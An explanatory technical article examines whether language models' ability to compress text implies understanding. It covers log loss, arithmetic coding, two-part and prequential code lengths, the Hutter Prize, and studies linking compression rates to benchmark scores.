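# Compressing data versus using few parameters: how to judge the argument that compression implies understanding

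## The argument from compression to understanding, and the quantities it mixes

Compression means storing information in less space. Lossless methods, such as ZIP, give the original back exactly, while lossy methods, such as JPEG, give back an approximation. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a close mathematical connection to compression, because a program that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Many people have concluded from this that because the models compress, they must understand.

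Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training a language model makes it compress text.
2. Nothing can compress text without finding structure in it.
3. Finding the structure in something is at least part of understanding it.
4. So language models understand, at least in part, what the text is about.

Step 3 has a research tradition behind it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) discusses a line of work that ties learning or understanding a thing to being able to describe it simply. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, survey the same tradition and compare it with what philosophers usually mean by "understanding": grasping how facts connect, explaining them, and coping with unfamiliar cases.

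They also give two examples relevant to the move from step 2 to step 4. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue, by abbreviating its recurring terms. Both would have found structure, Kepler in the motion of the planets and the stenographer in the notation, but only Kepler's laws can be used to predict where Venus will be next month.

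Step 1 is also ambiguous about whether the data or the model gets small. On the first reading, a computer uses the model to store a book in a fraction of the usual space and can recover it letter for letter. On the second, the model counts as small because it holds a great deal of knowledge in comparatively few adjustable numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is natural to think of such a model as a digest of its training text, and Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* treats it as a lossy compression of the data.

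Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the two readings as "data compression" and "model compression". Other work uses "compression" more loosely. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that even in learning theory, some researchers measure the compression of a network's weights and others the compression of its internal representations. They add that it has been unclear whether these are one property or "distinct phenomena that share a name".

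### Models, parameters, tokens and bits

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a reply, the computer picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare the model to a very big machine covered in dials. Each dial is a parameter, or weight, which is an adjustable number that helps determine the probabilities. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

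The model's parameters start at random values, so the untrained model produces gibberish. In training, the model receives a passage with its last word missing and predicts that word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word, then adjusts all the parameters to make that word slightly more probable and the others slightly less. After trillions of such examples, the predictions improve, including on text that was not in the training data.

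A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It is also the unit of file size (eight bits make a byte), and prediction connects the two uses. If a sender and a receiver both run the same model, the sender has to transmit only the information that the model's predictions don't already provide. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to transmit. At a probability of 1/8 it takes three bits, and at 1/1,000 about ten. In general, the number of bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is called the log loss. It is zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and large when the model was confident in a different token, because that left little probability for the actual one.

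### Four quantities

The **parameter count** is the number of adjustable values in the network. The network's size in bits also depends on how precisely the computer stores each value.

The **model description length**, written L(M), is the number of bits it takes to specify the model M itself. It can change a lot while the parameter count stays the same. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that the file for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, takes 3.44 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.54 gigabytes at about 2.5 bits per parameter. The lower precision also reduced the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 91.2 to 25.3.

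The parameter count can also rise while the limit on L(M) stays fixed. In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest, described in its *What Parameter Golf taught us*, to predict unseen web text as well as possible with 16 megabytes for the weights and training code together. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses the entries. Many entrants cut the precision of their weights from eight bits to six, which freed about four megabytes. They used the space for more parameters, increasing the number of layers from nine to eleven and making the layers wider. Together with other changes, this improved the best verified score from 1.2244 to about 1.146 bits per byte of text.

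The **data code length**, written L(D|M), is the number of bits it takes to store a dataset D losslessly when the model M supplies the predictions. It is the sum of the log losses over the whole text:

L(D|M) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, and each probability takes into account all the tokens before it. With arithmetic coding, a standard way of turning probabilities into a file, the actual file is almost exactly this long. Its size therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual training procedure lowers the log loss, which is the same thing as shortening the data code. On this reading, step 1 of the argument is close to a mathematical fact.

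The **total**, L(M) + L(D|M), is the length of a message from which a receiver could recover the data without already having the model. Yang and colleagues explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice first sends the model's parameters, then the data in the code those parameters define, so the scheme is called a "two-part code". Adding a bit to the model shortens the total only if it removes more than one bit from the encoded data. The saving comes from repetition. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) puts it, a recurring pattern can go into the model once instead of into the encoded data each time it appears.

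Queloz and Beckmann count a model as compressing the data only if this total is smaller than L(D), the length of the data without a model. They also allow the weight on L(M) to vary with the purpose. A physicist looking for a unifying law has reason to set it higher than an ethnographer studying the particulars of one culture would.

The parameter count, which companies advertise, is not a reliable substitute for L(M) in the total. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between parameter count and effective complexity in neural networks as unclear, and the Qwen files show how far parameter count and file size can diverge.

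An example from Delétang and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of quantity. They tested models of very different sizes on the same billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The smallest was a network of 200,000 parameters that they had trained on the first tenth of that text. The largest was Chinchilla 70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters. They charged two bytes for each parameter. In megabytes, their percentages come to this:

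| | Small network | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 200,000 | 70 billion |
| Model description length | 0.4 MB | 140,000 MB |
| Data code length | 309 MB | 83 MB |
| Total | 309 MB | 140,083 MB |
| The text with no model | 1,000 MB | 1,000 MB |

Chinchilla predicts text so well that its data code for Wikipedia is 8.3% of the original size, about a quarter as long as the small network's. But that figure excludes the model itself, which has 350,000 times as many parameters as the small network. Sending Chinchilla along with the compressed text would mean sending 140 times as much data as the original file.

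The second fact depends on the amount of text, because the model's size is counted only once, while the space saved grows with the text. If Chinchilla kept predicting equally well, the package would become smaller than the raw text at a little over 150 gigabytes of text. Still, anyone who calls one of these two models the better compressor has to say which row of the table they mean.

### Memorisation, abstraction, packing and shared rules

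None of the four quantities reveals how a model arrives at its right answers. For that, four more terms are needed.

Memorisation is the retention of information about particular data. Morris and colleagues contrast it with generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. Their example is a training text that asks for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces the digits may have stored them or done the arithmetic, and the output alone doesn't show which. They also point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum, in which case it had no stored answer to repeat.

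An abstraction is a representation or rule that works on many cases, including ones that were absent from training. The most important kind here is the shared rule, a single mechanism that yields many answers, so that describing further cases takes almost no additional bits. Queloz and Beckmann's smallest example is the string ABABAB, which shrinks to the instruction "Repeat AB". If the string were a million letters long, the description would grow only by the few digits needed to state the length.

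Packing means storing separate items in the same parameters, where each item still takes up its own bits. Networks can pack because of superposition, which lets them represent more features of the input than they have dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions.

Two toy tasks illustrate the difference. The first is to memorize 10,000 telephone numbers of seven random digits each. Each number carries about 23 bits, and the whole list about 232,500. A network might use every weight to help store many numbers, which could take fewer parameters than giving each number its own weights. But no layout can be expected to store the list in much less than 232,500 bits without losing information, and each additional number will add about 23 bits.

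The second job is to know the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Storing them as a table of unrelated answers takes about 76,000 bits. The schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one takes a fixed number of bits and gives all 10,000 answers. It also gives the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 without needing any more bits.

A network that gets all 10,000 sums right might contain the table, the procedure, or some of each. It can also pack several rules into the same weights, so finding packing in a network does not rule out that it contains rules.

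We can't tell the two apart from a shorter data code either. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the already competitive entries in OpenAI's contest, only one technique, blending in n-gram statistics, was still associated with clearly better scores. These statistics are a lookup table of how often different continuations have followed a given short string, and adding them seems to have helped networks that already predicted well.

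### Questions to put to the argument

Someone who meets the claim that a model understands because it compresses can test it with the following questions, roughly in this order.

1. How short is the data code, on which text, and compared with what? A figure for text that the model saw in training is weaker evidence than the same figure for new text.
2. Does the figure include the cost of the model? If it does, there is more than one way to charge for it. Alice can send the weights, or she can send the data piece by piece while Bob retrains an identical model on what has arrived so far, in which case she never sends the weights at all.
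3. If the claim is about doing a lot with few parameters, how many bits does each parameter carry?
4. Could superposition account for the saving? A network that overlaps unrelated items needs fewer dimensions than one that keeps them apart, and it need not have found any connection between them.
5. What evidence is there of a shared rule, as opposed to packed items? Answers on cases left out of training are the obvious place to start. The inner workings of the network are another.
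6. What does a network do when the data exceed its capacity, meaning the largest number of bits of arbitrary data that training can make a network of that size store? It might find a rule, but it might also drop some items or blur them together.
7. Does "compression" mean the same thing in every step of the argument? Evidence that a model shortens text cannot support a step that needs the model itself to be small.
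8. With one meaning held fixed throughout, how much of the conclusion is left, and what would the model be understanding: the notation, the language, or the world that the text describes?

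## Measuring how far a model shortens its data

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, can use a language model's probabilities to encode a message in bits. It turns the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The better the model predicts the message, the fewer digits that number needs.

### How arithmetic coding works

The sender's computer starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and runs the model to get a probability for every token that could come first. It divides the interval into one piece per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and keeps the piece for the token that actually comes first. Then it runs the model again, with the first token as context, and divides the piece it kept in the same way. It repeats this until the end of the message. Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so there is always a piece to keep, though it may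 be tiny.

Suppose the message is "the cat sat", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The position of each piece depends on the order in which the computer lays out the tokens, and any order will do if the receiver uses the same one. One possible order gives these intervals:

| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
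| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| sat | 0.8 | 0.275 to 0.375 | 0.1 |

The sender now needs a binary number that falls inside the final interval. Each binary digit selects one half of the remaining range, so the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 narrow it to 0–0.5, then 0.25–0.5, then 0.25–0.375, then 0.3125–0.375. That last range lies within the final interval, so the sender can stop and transmit 0101. The message takes four bits, compared with 88 bits for its eleven characters as ordinary text.

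To decode it, the receiver runs the same model with no context and makes the same first division. The number 0101 stands for 0.3125, which lies between 0 and 0.5, so the first word is "the". The receiver then runs the model on "the", divides the interval from 0 to 0.5, and finds 0.3125 in the piece for "cat". Repeating this step gives "sat". To know when to stop, the receiver needs either the length of the message or an end marker.

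### Why the file is as long as the log loss

Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the token that came next. The final width is therefore the product of all the probabilities, here 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Each binary digit halves the range, so it takes about −log₂ w digits to pick out an interval of width w. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives:

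−log₂(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 1 + 2 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits

The three terms on the right are the log losses of the three words. The same steps work for a message of any length and give the formula for the data code length L(D|M).

The real file is slightly longer than the summed log loss, because it has to contain a whole number of bits. *Lossless data compression by large models*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, shows that the file's length is at most this sum, rounded up, plus one bit. The overhead is therefore less than two bits for the entire message, whatever its length. Limited numerical precision adds a little more, but Delétang and colleagues describe this as negligible with ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

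Spreading the rounding over the whole message matters a lot for language models, which are often nearly certain of the next token. A token with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, whereas a code that gave every token its own whole number of bits would need at least one bit for it.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so two networks that give the same probabilities produce files of the same length, even if one has a thousand times as many parameters.

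More parameters don't guarantee a shorter code. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a language model of 135 million parameters with several lightweight predictors that adapt to the file during compression. It compressed a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia to 0.939 bits per byte. FineZip, which uses a model about 60 times as large, compressed it to 1.024.

There is also a limit to how short the code can get. If p stands for the true probabilities of the process that produces the text, and q for the model's probabilities, the expected code length is:

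H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. KL(p‖q) is the penalty for using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Training can reduce the penalty but not the entropy. Entropy accounts for the full length of random data, and when Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B to compress a gigabyte of such data, the output was 100.8% of the original size.

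### Any compressor can also predict

A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. One example is gzip, a standard compression program that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. If adding a character to a text makes the compressed file k bits longer, that character gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Repeating this for every possible character gives a prediction of the next one, which can be used to generate text.

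Delétang and colleagues tried this with a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. Gzip produced jumbled letters, while Chinchilla produced grammatical, though not always accurate, sentences about peerages. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* proves that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a class called "monotone".

This equivalence is awkward for anyone who wants to infer understanding directly from compression. Gzip reduces the billion bytes of Wikipedia in Delétang and colleagues' test to 32.3% of their original size, and hardly anyone would say it understands the text. An argument from compression therefore has to depend on how much further a language model compresses the same data, and on what accounts for the difference.

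### Reading a compression figure

Papers report code lengths in several units. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks language models by how well they compress text, uses a percentage:

compression rate = 100 × code length in bits / (8 × number of bytes)

The compression rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, so one bit per byte is a rate of 12.5%. Like most such measures, it doesn't count the space needed to store the model's parameters. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 0.85 bits per byte for transformer-based compression of Wikipedia text and 2.58 for gzip, which are rates of 10.6% and 32.3%. Other papers divide the original size by the compressed size, so a ratio of 4 means the compressed file is a quarter of the original size.

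Bits per token are harder to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. The unit used for the original text's size can also distort comparisons with older software. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports a ratio of 0.77 for gzip on chat text, far worse than its usual ratio of about a third, partly because the paper measures the original in tokens instead of bytes.

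A compressor's result also depends on how much text it can use at once. Language models work within a limited context, so researchers often cut the data into short pieces, which handicaps programs that look for repetitions across a whole file. *Lossless data compression by large models* reports that zpaq, a strong conventional compressor, reduces a collection of medical abstracts to 47.8% of its original size when the text is in short pieces and to 18.9% when it is merged into one file. The paper's language model reduces it to 9.1%, so its advantage over zpaq is about fivefold in the first case and twofold in the second.

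### Images, sound and text

The best-known measurements come from Delétang and colleagues in 2023, who applied Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, to images and recorded speech. According to their abstract, it compressed ImageNet image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and LibriSpeech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. PNG and FLAC are specialised formats for images and audio. These are raw rates, which leave out the size of the model. The paper's main table lists slightly worse figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, but they are still better than those for PNG and FLAC.

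Delétang and colleagues converted each image into small greyscale patches and each recording into pieces of about 64 milliseconds, then fed the bytes to Chinchilla as if they were text. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt to pictures or sound only within a single piece of 2,048 bytes. They found that the compression rate improved as the model got further into a piece, which suggests that it was picking up regularities.

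A model's code length depends heavily on the data. In "Language Modeling Is Compression", a small network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size. The same network more than doubled the size of images and speech, because it gave low probabilities to the bytes that came next.

The result for sound has turned out to depend on the format. An audio file stores the sound wave as a long series of numbers, and its bit depth is the number of bits in each. Delétang and colleagues had reduced theirs to 8 bits, whereas CDs use 16 and professional recordings often use 24. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested all three. In percentages of the original size, some of their results are:

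| Recording | FLAC | Llama 2, trained on text | Network trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105% | 56% | 48% |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61% | 93% | 68% |

The text-trained model beat FLAC on only one dataset, the 8-bit spoken digits. Networks trained on audio did better at 16 bits, but at 24 bits FLAC beat them too. Long and colleagues suggest that the lowest bits of a 24-bit recording may be mostly inaudible noise, for which FLAC's method is already close to ideal. If so, much of the file is random, and no model could compress that part. The 2023 finding is real, but it is weak evidence that a text model understands sound in general.

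*Lossless data compression by large models* describes LMCompress, a system that uses a different model for each type of data. It stored a set of photographs at 14.6% of their original size, against 31.2% for the JPEG XL format, but took almost 13 hours, compared with about a minute and a half for JPEG XL. It stored one set of speech recordings at 18.3% of their original size, against 25.4% for OptimFROG, the best of the conventional audio compressors tested. The audio model had only 0.3 billion parameters, and it compressed all three audio datasets further than a method adapted from Delétang and colleagues.

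In *Understanding is Compression*, an earlier version of that paper, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) take such results as support for the idea that better understanding gives better compression. But they had no separate test of understanding. They treated a model as understanding images, for example, because it had trained on a lot of images. The experiments show that training on a kind of data usually improves the predictions for it, by varying amounts. In the published figures, extra training on medical abstracts changed the rate from 9.08% to 9.06%, while extra training on legal texts lowered it from 5.86% to 4.90%.

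For chat text, the gain from specialised training can be much larger. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each trained on conversations about one topic. The matching adapter halved the compressed length of new conversations, from a ratio of 0.18 to 0.09. An adapter for the wrong topic still lowered the ratio to 0.13 on average, so more than half of the saving didn't require knowledge of the topic. The paper attributes this to patterns of language that the conversations share. Much of the improvement may therefore resemble the stenographer's savings on Brahe's catalogue more than Kepler's.

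Memorisation can also shorten the code. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% on Wikipedia text may partly reflect passages it had already seen. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) gives figures for three models of similar size. Their results were fairly close on 1,000 random Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3.1 at 7.0%, Mistral at 7.4% and Qwen 2.5 at 8.2%. On Jane Austen's *Emma*, Llama reached 6.1%, but Mistral only 10.7% and Qwen 11.8%. Perhaps Llama had memorised more of the novel, which would explain the gap, but the code lengths can't confirm it.

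### Compression and test scores

If models that produce shorter codes are more capable, they should score higher on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* using 31 public models from many organisations, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen families.

They assembled three collections of text, each of roughly 100 to 130 million characters: web pages, computer code (mostly Python) and mathematics papers. They used the most recent text they could get, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens and calculated its bits per character, which is the summed log loss divided by the number of characters. Then they compared each model's result with its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical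 reasoning.

The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. A model's average score typically differed from the fitted line by about three percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95.

The relationship was much weaker when the compressed text didn't match the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared compression of web pages with scores in mathematics. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation after finding signs that these had trained on benchmark questions, and Qwen's scores were indeed higher than its compression would predict. They also tested only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether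 the result should carry over to code, because programs have strict syntax and formally defined abstractions that ordinary language lacks.

Even so, this is good evidence that bits per character can help rank base models. It is much weaker evidence about how the models produce their answers. More data, computation and parameters all tend to lower the log loss and raise test scores, so the two could be correlated whatever the models had learned.

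*Compression Hacking* (2025) shows how strongly model size can affect a compression measure. It calculates "compression" from the geometry of a model's internal representations rather than from the data code length. The measure's correlation was 0.935 with model size, but only 0.445 with ability across different architectures. Within a single family of models, its correlation with ability was at least 0.829. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose measure correlated with ability across families, but it is a reason to be wary of any correlation among models that differ mainly in size.

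The benchmarks don't settle the matter either, because storing facts can raise scores on some of them. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of −0.951 with bits per character. The correlation was −0.890 for MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to a mismatch between MMLU and web text, and to HellaSwag scores already near the top of the scale. But a network could do very well at trivia by storing many separate facts in its weights, with no shared rule connecting them.

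A model might save the same 500 bits on an article by recalling names and dates, or by following the argument well enough to anticipate the conclusion. Code length can't distinguish these cases because it is only the total number of bits.

### The decoder needs the same model

The bits 0101 stand for "the cat sat" only if the receiver's model divides the interval the same way as the sender's. With a different model, the same four bits could decode to something else. So nobody can read Chinchilla's short file for Wikipedia without also having Chinchilla.

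The compressor NNCP trains its network on the file as it goes, so the receiver needs no copy of the weights in advance. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) lists variants of NNCP and of another program, CMIX, as the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark.

The two computers can have identical weights and still calculate slightly different probabilities, because computers round numbers as they go and doing the same operations in a different order can change the last digits. This rarely matters in ordinary use. In arithmetic coding, though, a tiny difference can put the number in the wrong piece of the interval, which produces a wrong token and changes the context for every token after it.

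Adler and Tang encoded 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short extracts from *Emma* on one MacBook Pro, then tried to decode them with the same Llama 3.1 model on another MacBook Pro with a different chip. With standard arithmetic coding, none of the 150 files decoded correctly. Their method rounds the probabilities to coarser values and adds "helper bits" that specify how the receiver should round. When they set the method to tolerate a large enough mismatch between the machines, all 150 files decoded correctly. But in their wider tests with Llama 3.1, that setting made the compressed Wikipedia articles about three times as long, and *Emma* about three and a half times.

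## Deciding how to charge for the model

Bob needs Alice's model to decode the data she sends, so anyone making a claim about compression has to decide whether to count the model's size. How much it is fair to count depends on whether Bob already has the trained model, only the program that trains it, or neither.

### Charging nothing

Raw compression rates, which leave out the model's size, are a fair comparison when the sender and receiver would both have the model anyway, or when the text is so new that no model could have trained on it.

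They are a poor test when the text is public and the model is large. The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, describes the extreme case of a model that gives one file probability 1 and every other file probability 0. It encodes that file in zero bits, but only because it contains the whole file. A network that has memorised parts of a test text gains the same kind of advantage.

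### Charging for the stored weights

The two-part code closes this loophole, because a passage that the model has stored costs bits inside the model instead of in the encoded data. Delétang and colleagues report the result as an adjusted compression rate:

adjusted rate = (size of the weights + size of the encoded data) / size of the original data

At two bytes per weight, the charge almost reverses the ranking on their billion bytes of Wikipedia:

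| Compressor | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Ordinary compression software can't shrink a model's weights by much. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter network, the result was still 92.2% of the original size.

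They also trained networks of many sizes on Wikipedia text and found that the best model size grows with the amount of text. For a given amount of text, a larger network lowers the adjusted rate up to the best size, but beyond that the extra weights take up more space than they save.

A network of a suitable size can compress data better than conventional software, even when its weights count toward the compressed size. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) trained networks with millions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, then used them to compress a gigabyte of data from other sources. Its best result for audio, counting the weights, was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

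This charge is fair when the question is whether a particular dataset justifies a particular model, but it is harsh on general-purpose models. Chinchilla's weights also hold what it learned from books, websites and computer code, and the adjusted rate counts all of that against one extract from an encyclopedia. If the 32-gigabyte model that Morris and colleagues mention were charged against its own training text instead, the weights would add only about 0.05% to the size of that text, which is about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

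### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize, a contest that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds, uses the two-part rule. Entrants compress enwik9, the same billion bytes of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used. Their score is the size of the compression program plus the size of an archive that recreates the file without any other input. The programs can't use a graphics processor or more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and must finish in roughly 50 hours on the contest's test machine. Anyone who beats the record by at least 1% receives a share of 500,000 euros equal to the percentage improvement.

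The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original size, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Chinchilla compresses the file further, to 83 megabytes, but an entry based on it would also have to include its 140 gigabytes of weights. Matt Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses a similar rule, adding the size of a zipped decompressor to the size of the compressed file.

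The rule works only if a bit in the model counts as much as a bit in the data. Suppose the contest counted each bit of the model as half a bit. An entrant could then move all the encoded data into the program and halve its contribution to the total without finding any new pattern, and the best entries would store the text. This is a problem for Queloz and Beckmann's suggestion that the weight on L(M) can vary with the purpose, because at any weight below one, moving encoded data into the model lowers the total.

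Penalizing a model by its number of parameters is even easier to exploit, because the digits of a single real number could encode all of enwik9. According to the Hutter Prize page, two standard statistical penalties of this kind would add very little for that number: about 15 bits under BIC and about 1 bit under AIC.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, accepts that the contest's rule prevents cheating but argues that it also excludes the models most worth measuring. Gwern considers a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model breaks even after:

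8 trillion bits / 0.01 bits per byte = 800 trillion bytes

That is 800 terabytes of text. The same calculation gives a smaller figure for Delétang and colleagues' models. Chinchilla 70B takes up 126 gigabytes more than Chinchilla 7B and lowers the raw compression rate on Wikipedia from 10.2% to 8.3%. If those rates held, the larger model would make up for its extra size after about 6.6 terabytes.

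Gwern proposes instead to score models on text written after they are submitted. The organisers would test how well each model predicted new edits to Wikipedia, with a fixed limit on computation. Every entrant would receive the current champion's predictions and earn points only by improving on them. For ranking modern models, this seems a better defence against memorised answers than a limit on size, since nobody can store text that does not exist yet. But the test no longer measures how compact a model is. A winning model could still rely on an enormous store of separate facts, as long as they helped predict the later edits.

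### Charging for the training procedure

A compressor can use a large network without counting its weights in the compressed size and still follow the Hutter Prize's rules on size. An untrained network can be described briefly by its layout, its learning algorithm and the recipe for its starting values. Alice and Bob can both start from that description and use a prequential code.

1. Alice encodes the first block of data using the untrained network's predictions and sends it to Bob.
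2. Bob decodes the block. Both of them train their own copy of the network on it, using the same program and the same random seed, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice encodes the second block using the improved network.
4. They repeat this until Bob has all the data.

At the end Bob also has the trained network, although Alice never sent him a single weight. The length of the code is:

L_preq(D) = −log₂ p₀(B₁) − log₂ p₁(B₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(Bₙ)

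Here B₁, B₂ and so on are the blocks, p₀ is the untrained model, and p₁ is the model after training on the first block. A complete account also includes the training program, which is usually short. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that an exact calculation would require retraining the model from scratch for every new item, which is why researchers use blocks.

Suppose the data consist of four blocks of 1,000 symbols, and the cost per symbol falls as the network learns:

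| Block | Bits per symbol | Bits for the block | Bits above the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Total | | 20,500 | 6,500 |

If the trained network could encode the whole text at its final rate of 3.5 bits per symbol, someone who already had the network would need only 14,000 bits to recover the text. The other 6,500 bits are the implied size of what the network learned. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret this difference as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the data. The difference is also the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

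This calculation does not include the number of weights. With a two-part code, the total would be 30,000 bits for a network of 1,000 weights at 16 bits each, and more than 16 million bits for a network of a million such weights. With the prequential code, the total is 20,500 bits for both networks if they learn at the same pace.

A network also can't reduce its prequential code length just by storing the data it has seen. Alice encodes each block before the network trains on it, so stored data helps only if some of it recurs or resembles later data. This rules out training curves from repeated passes over the same data, where the loss may fall because the network has memorized it.

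This charge is fair for measuring how well a learning procedure can find the patterns in a dataset from scratch. NNCP works this way, training on the file as it compresses it. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, its second version used a 56-million-parameter network to beat CMIX, a strong conventional program, on enwik9. At two bytes each, those weights would take up 112 megabytes, more than the whole record entry in the Hutter Prize.

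Prequential coding takes more computation, because Bob has to repeat all of Alice's training to read the file. Delétang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it would have required a great deal of computation for their models. According to the Hutter Prize page, large networks that train this way are too slow for its contest.

### Image labels under each charge

Blier and Ollivier compared several charges on two standard collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. In their set-up, Bob already has the images and Alice has to send him the correct labels. With ten equally likely labels and no model, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. In thousands of bits, the totals are:

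| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22–24 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures count only the weights of previously published networks, so the true totals would be even higher. The variational code saves space by describing each weight only as precisely as necessary.

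Under a two-part code, these networks don't compress the labels, because sending the labels without a model would take far less space. But the prequential code reduces the MNIST labels to about 2% of their original size, using a network that classifies 99.5% of test images correctly.

The prequential code has a weakness called the catch-up problem. A large network may predict badly when it has seen only a few examples, and the bits it wastes early on stay in the total. After about 1,000 images, Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 needed fewer bits to encode each new label than using no model would, but its running total did not fall below the no-model total until about 5,000 images. Switching between models along the way reduces this loss.

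Networks can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels with 100% accuracy on the training images, but no code can be expected to shorten those labels, because the earlier ones don't help predict the next. Blier and Ollivier prove that any coding method has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on the 199,000 bits of random MNIST labels. A network can therefore be perfectly accurate on its training data without compressing the labels at all.

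### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also learn without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Chinchilla did this when its predictions improved within a single image patch or snippet of speech. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that the log loss summed over a prompt is exactly a prequential code length, with the fixed network as the learning procedure and its temporary internal activity as the learned model. Training a network to predict the next item across many datasets therefore rewards it for finding patterns from few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that this favours simple patterns, which take less data to find.

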